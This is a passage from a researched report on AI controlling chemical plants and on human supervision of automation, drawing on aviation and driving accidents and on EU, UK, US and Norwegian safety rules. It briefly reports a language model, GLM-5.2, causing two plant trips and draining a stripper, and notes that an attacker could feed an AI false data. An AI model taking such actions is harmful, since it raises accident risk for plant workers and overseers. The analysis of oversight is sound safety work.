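The longest record comes from a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to JSR and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The AI uses a reinforcement learning algorithm that the control-system supplier Yokogawa developed with a Japanese university, and it controls two valves on one distillation tower. Conventional control had never kept the tower's level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

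The companies introduced the AI in stages. They trained it on a simulator and, according to Yokogawa (2022), checked its choices against past and live plant data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, adds that for six months operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The AI controlled the valves directly only after that. At one recommendation every 15 minutes, six months would produce about 17,000, which is a good test of routine control, but the trial would probably not include an upset that happens once a year.

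The AI then ran the tower for 35 days in early 2022 without anyone taking over. Yokogawa (2023) reported a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control. According to Control Global, the AI has now been in use for more than four years without a problem caused by the model. That is an impressive record for one tower, but at 95% confidence it does not rule out an average of one serious failure every 16 months.

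AI has since taken on larger tasks. ENEOS has used an AI system developed with Preferred Networks to run a butadiene extraction unit at its Kawasaki refinery since January 2023 (ENEOS, 2023). A second system has run the refinery's crude-oil distillation unit since January 2024. It keeps the unit steady when the type of crude changes, a planned and gentler version of the feed change that upset the tower at Toledo. In October 2025, Yokogawa announced that several AI agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This process removes carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulphide from natural gas.

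| Plant | What the AI controls | For how long | What can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi | Two valves on one tower | 35 days in 2022, then routine use for over four years in all | Fixed limits, alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown; operators can switch it off |
| Kawasaki crude unit | 13 valves, using 930 sensors | Since January 2024 | Not stated by ENEOS (2024) |
| Fadhili | Acid gas removal | Not stated; announced October 2025 | The plant's existing safety functions; Yokogawa (2025) does not mention an operator override |

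All these results come from companies that sell or use the systems. Yokogawa announced savings of 10% to 15% in steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) at Fadhili while a detailed evaluation was still under way.

None of this is evidence that AI can manage an abnormal situation on its own. The companies report steady control through changes of weather, feed and season, and at Yokkaichi they chose a task that operators already performed many times a day. Alhazmi tested unusual upsets, but only in simulation and with a different kind of AI. Nobody has yet published a trial in which a language model managed a serious upset in a working plant.

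Operators at Yokkaichi are also less able to stop the AI than they appear to be. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators called several times during the 35-day test to ask whether they could switch the AI off. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff now put the AI's reliability at 100%. Asking permission delays switching the AI off, and operators who have learned that its strange moves are usually good can no longer treat them as a warning sign.

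They also say that they can return to normal control if anything goes wrong. Normal control of these two valves used to mean an operator adjusting them every 15 minutes. Unless operators still practise, the fallback depends on a skill they have hardly used for four years, and Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose skills they didn't use.

Some planned sites will have even fewer people nearby. An article in POWER by a vice-president of Siemens Energy describes three Norwegian oil and gas platforms due to start production in 2027, two of them normally unmanned, with a control room on shore. The owner, Aker BP, hopes eventually to start them up with one button. The article says human operators must retain final authority over industrial AI, but when a platform is unmanned, nobody is there to operate a valve by hand.

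### AI near safety functions

Neve opposes using AI in ordinary control loops as well as in safety shutdowns. Yokkaichi is a fair counterexample for control loops, where the AI can correct a poor adjustment 15 minutes later. Even at Yokkaichi, ENEOS Materials kept conventional control wherever it already worked well.

Sinclair Koelemij, a consultant with over 45 years in process automation, accepts AI that optimises a plant if its authority is limited and people can override it (*Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, 2026). But process safety is based on the assumption that every controller will eventually be wrong, so a controller should never be its own last safeguard. He would bar AI from changing trip settings and from suppressing or bypassing safety functions. An attacker could also feed an AI false data, and the AI would move the plant towards an unsafe state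 while still working normally.

Koelemij warns of actions that are acceptable one by one but dangerous in sequence. GLM-5.2's two trips, published two months later, are examples of this, and neither involved an attacker.

The American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, take a similar position in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. It calls for limits on AI that controls equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can grow before operators notice them. It also calls for a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. At Yokkaichi, if operators had been required to approve every adjustment, they would have taken back most of the work that the AI was meant to remove.

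International standards bodies have not ruled out AI in safety functions. ISO/IEC's technical report on functional safety, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), covers both AI used inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI.

Alhazmi replies to the sceptics that limiting the AI's authority contains its errors. His model works below the safety instrumented system and cannot alter it, and he claims no safety integrity level for the model. He and Koelemij therefore agree about the trip itself, but they could still disagree about actions meant to prevent a trip, such as cutting production or releasing pressure. Letting the AI switch protective components on but not off is a sensible compromise, though a protective action can still do harm at the wrong moment, as when GLM-5.2 drained the stripper.

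The reply is sound as long as the trip works. Suppose that upsets require the trip once a year and that it fails one time in 100, which gives an accident once in 100 years. If an AI prevents nine in ten of those upsets but causes a new one every two years, the trip is needed 0.6 times a year, and an accident happens about once in 170 years. If the AI instead causes two new upsets a year, the trip is needed 2.1 times a year, and an accident happens about once in 48 years. An AI that never touches the safety function can therefore still double the accident rate, so a company would have to count the upsets the AI causes as carefully as the ones it prevents.

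## What happened when pilots and drivers were the safeguard?

Investigators have documented accidents involving supervised automation far more thoroughly in aircraft and cars than in process plants. An airliner records its sensor readings and control movements throughout the flight, and many cars store data and video from the seconds before a crash. Millions of cars also run similar software, so a regulator can compare hundreds of crashes. Investigators can often tell from these records whether supervision failed because the person lacked time, information, attention, authority or skill.

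The comparison with a plant has limits, as the table shows.

| | Airline pilot | Car driver | Control-room operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Seconds to minutes | Usually seconds | Minutes to hours |
| Training for failures | Regular simulator sessions | Usually none | Varies widely between sites |
| Help | A second pilot | Usually none | Often colleagues nearby |
| Last resort | Fly by hand and land | Brake or pull over | Shut the process down |

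A driver usually has far less time to react than the five minutes that the operator of HSE's petrol tank has before the trip. Crashes caused by lack of time are therefore weak evidence about a plant where trouble develops over hours. Crashes caused by poor information or wandering attention are more relevant, because extra time does not fix either problem.

### The 737 MAX: a response that Boeing assumed

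On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and on each a faulty sensor had activated a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to lift the nose when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. If one sensor reported too high an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, to lower the nose. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. They could stop it permanently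 with two cutout switches.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how the company assessed the hazard. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, counter it with the normal controls and immediately relieve the extra force on the control column. If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure they had memorised. Boeing therefore rated the hazard "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The rating mattered because guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, does not accept a design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe.

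Boeing tested its assumptions with pilots in a simulator. It moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. But the test did not include the faulty sensor or the other alerts it would trigger.

Both accident crews faced those alerts before MCAS activated. As the aircraft left the ground, the false reading set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings fell below the first officer's, and the disagreement triggered alerts. MCAS activated only after each crew had retracted the flaps, when they were already dealing with what looked like a different problem.

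The Lion Air crew repeatedly countered MCAS, which lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes, but they did not fully counter the last few inputs. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, as Boeing had expected, but not immediately. By then the aircraft was badly out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. With electric trim off, only a hand wheel could move the stabiliser, and the first officer said it was not working. About 32 seconds before impact, the crew seem to have turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again.

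These pilots were alert and had the authority to switch MCAS off. They chiefly lacked information, because nothing in the cockpit showed them which of several procedures mattered most. They also had little time. A committee of the US House of Representatives found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt stressed that the agency's recommendations concerned the assumptions and did not analyse what the pilots did.

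In a process plant, this would be an error of dependence, because the sensor that started the dangerous movement also set off the alerts that made it harder to diagnose. An analyst who counts on a human response to a fault has to consider how else that fault will affect the control room.

### Crews that recovered

The same Lion Air aircraft had the same failure on its previous flight, and that crew landed safely. They reversed several MCAS inputs before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned the cutout switches off, turned them back on, saw the problem return, and switched them off again. He and the first officer trimmed the aircraft with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight, with the stick shaker still going. Another pilot was travelling in the cockpit and could help.

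Even in this success, the crew did not respond as Boeing had assumed, since they took several inputs to identify the problem. The next crew was also left unprotected. The captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light but, according to the NTSB, did not mention the automatic trim. The 2019 recovery at Toledo was similarly wasted, because the investigation that followed left the dangerous route for naphtha open.

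Three crews are known to have faced this failure, and one saved the aircraft. If crews failed one time in ten, a rate often assumed for operators responding to an alarm, the chance of two or more failures among three crews would be about 3%. The sample is biased, however, because investigators might never have heard about a crew that coped easily.

The captain of Qantas flight 72 made a better-known recovery. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending data with false spikes to the flight control computers. A software flaw let some of the spikes through, and the computers pushed the nose down. People and loose objects hit the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his sidestick. This seemed to do nothing at first, and the aircraft lost 650 feet before he recovered it. Less than three minutes later, it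 dived again and lost 400 feet.

The crew could not tell what was wrong or whether it would recur. False stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding, and fault messages scrolled faster than the crew could deal with them. They flew by hand to Learmonth airfield and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

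The crew's skill clearly mattered, because they landed an aircraft whose computers they could no longer trust. But they had advantages that the 737 MAX crews lacked. They had 37,000 feet to recover in, and the computers' nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, after which the sidestick worked normally, whereas MCAS resumed every time the pilots stopped correcting it. No pilot could have prevented the injuries, most of which happened in the first dive. Flight 72 is good evidence that people can handle a failure nobody planned for, provided that the initial malfunction is survivable and they can then regain control from the automation.

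### Tempe: nothing else was going to brake

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the safety driver, an employee at the wheel, was supposed to watch the road and intervene if needed. The safety driver had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB.

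NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The classification changes to "unknown", and the system plans to steer around her |
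| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, but delays any braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alarm and begins to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | The safety driver takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at about 63 km/h |

KPBS (2019) reported that the car's system could not recognise the pedestrian as a jaywalker because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside a crossing. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was moving into the car's path.

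Uber had built in the one-second delay to prevent the car from braking hard for false alarms. If hard braking could not avoid a collision, the system would only slow the car gently and leave any further action to the safety driver. By a rough calculation, hard braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed by about half. The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking could have helped, but Uber disabled them during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the crash, its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

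The safety driver was therefore the only remaining safeguard, and she was looking down until about a second before the impact. NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. At the car's speed of about 71 km/h, a driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked hard would need just under 60 metres to stop. Herzberg was about 110 metres away when the radar first detected her.

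The safety driver was not paying attention, but the system also gave her no information until 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on it. Sounding the alarm earlier would have caused many more false alarms, because the system had not yet identified what it had detected. A few months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second employee who had helped the driver in each test car. The NTSB blamed the driver's inattention for the crash and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

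An operator would be in much the same position if a company disabled the conventional trips to keep those trips from interfering, and left the operator to check an AI alone. Companies can reasonably want to avoid false trips, but they should not do it by leaving a bored person as the only protection.

### Tesla's Autopilot: 956 crashes

Tesla asks its customers to watch the road, a job Uber paid its safety driver to do. Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated Autopilot after Teslas hit emergency vehicles stopped on the road. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reviews 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use.

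| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | None listed |
| Driver apparently switched off the steering by accident | 111 | None listed |
| Involved Full Self-Driving Beta, a more capable system | 75 | 1 |
| Excluded: another vehicle at fault, Autopilot irrelevant or not fully on, or cause unclear | 377 | 15 |
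| Other | 37 | None listed |

In the frontal crashes, drivers mostly had time to react but were not paying attention. In 109 of these crashes, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them (54%), including 19 where it was at least ten. Only eight drivers had less than two seconds. In 82% of the 135 crashes where NHTSA could establish how drivers reacted, they did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

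The other two main types had different causes. A car that loses grip leaves its lane almost immediately, so even an attentive driver has little time to react. In the accidental switch-offs, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to cancel the automatic steering, while the cruise control kept the car moving. These drivers often did not know that they were now steering. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the automatic steering switched off.

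The design encouraged some of this inattention. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched off its automatic steering, whereas the competing systems that NHTSA tested paused and resumed by themselves. NHTSA also considered the name "Autopilot" misleading, and concluded that Tesla put few limits on the system's use and only weakly checked whether drivers were engaged. Drivers had crashed while meeting all of Tesla's requirements for staying engaged, so the check evidently did not measure whether they were paying attention.

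These figures do not show that Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall, because the sample, like the plant accident databases, leaves out people who intervened in time. Tesla publishes crash rates with and without Autopilot, but it counts mainly crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. NHTSA considers the true crash rate with Autopilot uncertain and relied instead on how the crashes happened. That evidence supports the conclusion that supervision failed in these crashes, but it does not show how often supervision fails.

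Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger controls and warnings through a software update. By January 2026 it had updated 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA had opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the update worked, after 20 crashes in updated cars. Its opening document, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), notes that owners had to choose to turn on part of the update and could easily turn it off again.

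### Full Self-Driving: errors that drivers cannot foresee

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights. The driver must still supervise it, and now has to catch wrong actions as well as missed hazards. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into cars that had run red lights or entered oncoming lanes with FSD engaged. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured.

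Some cars stopped at a red light and then drove into the junction while it was still red. A driver who sees the car stop has good reason to think it has recognised the light. Several incidents occurred at one junction in Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault. NHTSA is examining whether such manoeuvres happen too unexpectedly for drivers to supervise them. Even an attentive driver might not have time to intervene, unlike in most of the frontal Autopilot crashes. However, most of the 58 reports are owners' complaints, and the investigation is only preliminary.

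A separate investigation concerns glare, fog and dust, which can obscure the view of the cameras that FSD relies on. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before any recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system either did not detect that its view was impaired or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update might have affected three of the nine.

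The missing condition here is information about the automation itself. NHTSA wrote to Tesla in July (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026) that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they had to intervene. A driver can see the fog but not how it affects the cameras. Likewise, an operator who can see all the plant's readings may be unable to tell that an AI has stopped responding to them sensibly.

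Imperfect supervision is much easier to accept when the automation's mistakes are slow or minor, and NHTSA has closed other Tesla investigations in which errors did little harm. In April 2026 it ended one into a feature that moves a parked car by remote control, whose incidents were mostly slow bumps without injuries (CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*). In July it closed another, covering 695,000 cars that had slowed unexpectedly, because the demonstrated hazard was low (Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026)).

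Serious crashes have continued. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla entered a closed section of motorway in California and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, although investigators had not confirmed that the system was active (Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026)).

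### What driver monitoring can improve

Driver monitoring checks whether the driver is paying attention. Older systems measure the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, while newer ones use a camera to follow the eyes and head. When the driver seems inattentive, the car gives a warning. If nothing changes, the car may give stronger warnings or switch off the assistance.

The clearest benefits concern fatigue. In a 2017 study of commercial drivers, Michael Fitzharris and colleagues used cameras to detect drowsiness events. Warnings in the cab reduced these events by 66% compared with no feedback, and alerting the employer as well reduced them by 95%. The drivers were driving manually, the study measured drowsiness rather than crashes, and one of the researchers worked for the company that made the system. Even so, the added effect of alerting the employer was large. Uber's test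 car also had a camera pointed at the safety driver, but the NTSB found that managers rarely looked at the recordings.

The evidence on partial automation is more mixed. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They received 3,858 warnings to pay attention and usually responded within seconds. But about half of the warnings came when drivers already had a hand on the wheel and weren't turning it enough for the sensor. Warnings evidently train drivers to do whatever cancels them, even if that is only nudging the wheel.

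Cameras make it harder for drivers to pass attention checks without looking at the road, but carmakers have been slow to use them well. In 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems and found 11 poor and only one acceptable. NHTSA was probably right that Tesla's competitors checked drivers more strictly, but most of them still set a low standard. Nobody has yet shown convincingly that monitoring reduces crashes among drivers supervising partial automation.

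Monitoring could have caught the safety driver in Tempe and perhaps many of the drivers in NHTSA's frontal crashes, but it would not have helped the 737 MAX pilots, who were giving the aircraft their full attention. In a control room, a camera could alert a supervisor that an operator had fallen asleep or left the console. At Texas City, it might well have shown the board operator looking at the level display, which gave a false reading.

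## What do laws and regulators require of human supervision?

Tesla drivers have crashed while meeting all of the car's requirements for staying engaged. Laws on hazardous plants could allow a similar problem, since none of them states how often a person must catch an automatic system's errors. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on supervising AI, but they do not take effect until December 2027 and will probably not cover most of the AI in chemical plants. Older laws on major accidents already apply, whether or not a plant uses AI.

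### Article 14, duty by duty

The AI Act requires human supervision for "high-risk" systems. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the AI and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. At a refinery, the provider might be a control-system supplier and the deployer the refinery's owner.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text in force since July 2026. The provider must design the AI so that people can supervise it effectively while it is in use. This supervision aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and foreseeable misuse. Supervision measures must match the risks, the AI's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them in, or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

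The provider must also supply the AI in a way that enables its supervisors to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose an AI controls the filling of HSE's example petrol tank.

- The operator must be able to understand what the AI can and cannot do, and to monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour. That would include knowing that the AI reads the level from the tank gauge and cannot tell when the gauge sticks.
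- The operator must be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially if the AI gives information or recommendations.
- The operator must be able to interpret the output correctly, for example to tell a measured level from a predicted one.
- The operator must be able to decide not to use the AI, or to disregard, override or reverse what it does. This takes permission as well as a button. The operators at Yokkaichi had a way to switch their AI off, but telephoned to ask whether they could.
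- The operator must be able to intervene, or to stop the AI with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Stopping the AI does not stop the petrol. The state is safe only if the inlet closes or conventional control takes over.

A further paragraph requires two people to confirm certain results separately, but it concerns only remote biometric identification.

The duty on automation bias is unusual because laws seldom name a psychological effect. It requires only awareness of the bias, not a reduction in errors. In the student experiments, training people about the bias did not reduce errors of omission. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the division of responsibility for reducing the bias as asymmetric. The provider has to make awareness possible, but the deployer decides how many other alarms the operator must answer and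 how much paperwork is needed to reject a recommendation. Article 26 does require deployers to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Baum and Laux read the Act as requiring that the person in a position to intervene also be prepared and able to do so effectively. On this interpretation, an operator with a stop button but no second reading of the level would not satisfy Article 14. The word "effectively" in the article's first paragraph supports this interpretation, though the Act does not define the word.

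### Does the Act cover a chemical plant?

An AI system can count as high-risk because of the sector it is used in or because it is part of a regulated product.

The list of sectors covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not include chemical manufacture, oil refining or fuel storage. A nuclear station supplies electricity, so an AI safety component there could be high-risk. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the Commission's draft guidelines add the condition that the deployer must be an officially designated "critical entity".

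Even in a listed sector, an AI that only advises people may fall outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of an AI that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage. It places this system outside the category because the warning only adds to the operator's options and a false warning would not cause an outage. That reasoning does not account for errors of omission, when the system gives no warning.

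The European Commission also says the category includes an AI that detects anomalies in grid data if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown, but not if a human operator checks the anomalies to inform a decision. A supplier could therefore describe the same product in a way that puts it inside or outside the category.

An AI system can also be high-risk as part of a regulated product, and this is how the Act is most likely to apply to a chemical plant. The AI must be a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment. These laws include those on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives an example under each: an AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown, and one that monitors gas concentrations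 and commands a shutdown.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed this category, then partly widened it. An AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation or convenience is no longer a safety component, but any AI whose failure "would endanger health and safety" is one, whatever its use.

If an AI that adjusts set values to save steam fails, the trip should still prevent an accident. The amended text does not make clear whether to take the trip into account when deciding if the AI is a safety component, and the Commission's examples support either reading. The Commission treats an AI that keeps a car in its lane as a safety component because it could steer into a collision. It does not treat an AI that plans maintenance on a gas pipeline as one, partly because the existing safety systems continue to work independently.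 The lane-keeping example is the better guide for an AI that moves valves, because an AI that causes extra upsets can raise a plant's accident rate even when the trip is independent.

It is also uncertain whether such an AI is part of a product. The pressure-equipment directive does not apply to a plant that a company assembles on site from separate pieces of equipment for its own use. An AI that the company adds to its control room may therefore be a component of the plant but not of any regulated product.

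| AI system | High-risk under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Triggers a shutdown when pressure in a vessel runs away | Yes, if the equipment needs third-party assessment |
| Protects people from a compressor or other machine | Machinery law will set the requirements instead of Article 14 |
| Adjusts set values at a refinery to save steam | Only if it is part of a regulated product and its failure would endanger people |
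| Explains alarms at a chemical plant | Probably not |
| Supports shutdown decisions on an electricity grid | Yes, by one of the Commission's examples |

The July amendment moved machinery out of the Act's main requirements. The Commission now has to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The table could still change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. For now, an alarm assistant could be high-risk at a power station but unregulated at a chemical plant whose accidents could kill more people.

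### When the rules apply

The European Union published the amending regulation on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later. It delays the start of the high-risk rules by 16 months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for regulated products, to 2 August 2028.

AI systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a pressure-shutdown AI in July 2028 can install identical units in new plants in 2035 without meeting Article 14. The regulation does not settle whether retraining the AI is a significant change in design.

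The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, and says the rest are still in development. Meanwhile, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has issued its own guideline on Article 14.

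### What major-hazard law already requires

The EU's Seveso III directive of 2012 applies to sites that hold more than set quantities of dangerous substances. It requires the company running each site to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents, and to have a safety management system that covers staff roles and training, operating procedures, alarm management and changes to the plant. Companies whose sites hold the largest quantities must also submit a safety report that describes how accidents could start, including through operational causes.

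Britain applies much the same rules through the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015, known as COMAH. The company must demonstrate to the regulator that it has taken all measures necessary. If it relies on an operator to stop a tank overflowing, inspectors can ask for the evidence, as HSE did after Buncefield. HSE expects companies to identify the tasks in which human error could cause or worsen a major accident, and to analyse how each could go wrong.

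American law is more specific about procedures. The process safety management standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires a hazard analysis that addresses human factors, and the company must revalidate it at least every five years. Written procedures must state the operating limits, the consequences of exceeding them and the steps to correct a deviation. They must also state when an emergency shutdown is required and assign responsibility for it to qualified operators. Operators at Toledo had similar authority to shut down, but it did not prevent the fire there. Operators need refresher training at least every three years. The standard exempts flammable liquids in ordinary atmospheric storage tanks, so it would generally not apply to a tank like the one at Buncefield.

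None of these laws was written for AI, but their rules on managing change should cover its use. Under OSHA's standard, a company that changes its process technology, equipment or procedures must first assess the effect on safety, update its procedures and train the people affected. Adding an AI that moves valves is plainly such a change. Retraining the AI is a harder case, because the standard exempts a "replacement in kind" that satisfies the design specification. A retrained model could meet the same specification and still make different mistakes, so a company would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

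Norway's offshore rules come closest to treating human supervision as equipment. They require companies to establish and maintain safety barriers, which can include tasks that people perform. In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), who work for the Norwegian energy company Equinor, apply these rules to AI. They classify an AI that shuts down equipment as part of a barrier. An AI that monitors the condition of safety equipment, or helps an operator handle a flood of alarms, is a performance shaping factor, which means it can improve or weaken a barrier. The company has to assess both possibilities.

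The advantage of this approach is that the company does not need a separate theory of AI risk. The risk assessment would cover an alarm assistant, along with the operator whose response it affects, even if no European AI rule applied to it. But Ringstad and colleagues offer a framework that is not yet a practical method, and they give no way to calculate how much an assistant changes an operator's error probability.

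### What regulators have said about AI

Regulators of hazardous industries have mostly applied their existing principles to AI instead of writing new rules. In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which sets out principles but creates no new requirements. The regulators distinguish uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. They advise developers to apply established safety engineering and to consider how people and AI will share the work.

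HSE takes a similar approach in British workplaces. It expects a company to assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety, including the risk of cyber attack, and to reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. That duty covers the advisory systems that the AI Act would probably not cover, but it does not define adequate supervision. Ringstad and colleagues report that Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, has warned that "AI is also a risk factor".

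The cyber security agencies went further in their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. CISA and its Australian counterpart wrote it with agencies from several other countries, including Britain, Canada and Germany. They advise against using language models for safety decisions. They also ask companies to understand AI's particular risks, justify each use, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. The guidance is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law unless another regulator adopts it as a benchmark.

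### The functional-safety standards

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries. Neither is a law, but HSE treats IEC 61511 as good practice, and OSHA accepts the American version as one way to meet its requirement for sound engineering.

IEC 61511 requires designers to take account of what operators can and cannot do, and to follow good human-factors practice in displays and controls. It normally requires a manual way to operate the final valves without the logic unit. This is stricter than Article 14's stop button because it still works when the automatic system has failed. IEC 61511 is also the only text discussed here that quantifies human supervision, allowing designers to claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from an ordinary alarm and the operator who responds to it.

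The standards allow little use of AI inside a safety function. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists using artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" for software at SIL 2 and above. A company may still do so, but it has to document its reasons. The entry predates modern machine learning and provides no useful guidance on an assistant that advises an operator.

ISO/IEC's 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety draws finer distinctions, classifying AI by its role and by how well existing methods can verify it. An AI may make decisions within a safety function, support one without deciding, help engineers develop one, or sit outside it. The report has a separate category for AI that is outside the safety function but can still affect it, for instance by making the trip operate more often. The AI at Yokkaichi would probably belong in that category, although the AI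 Act's exemption for optimisation might mean that no duties apply to it.

The report also sorts AI technologies into those that engineers can verify with existing safety standards, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate method is known. It gives information but sets no requirements, so a company cannot certify a system against it. ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to follow it.

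### Can anyone test for compliance?

Ringstad and colleagues object that much of the work on AI risk relies too heavily on people as the final barrier and assumes that human oversight is feasible. They also think the AI Act's concept of risk, which they link to threats to social and human values, differs from the one used for major accidents. This second objection is slightly overstated, since Article 14 mentions health and safety before fundamental rights. But the Act's list of sectors supports it, because the list omits chemical plants, which a law designed around major accidents would almost certainly include.

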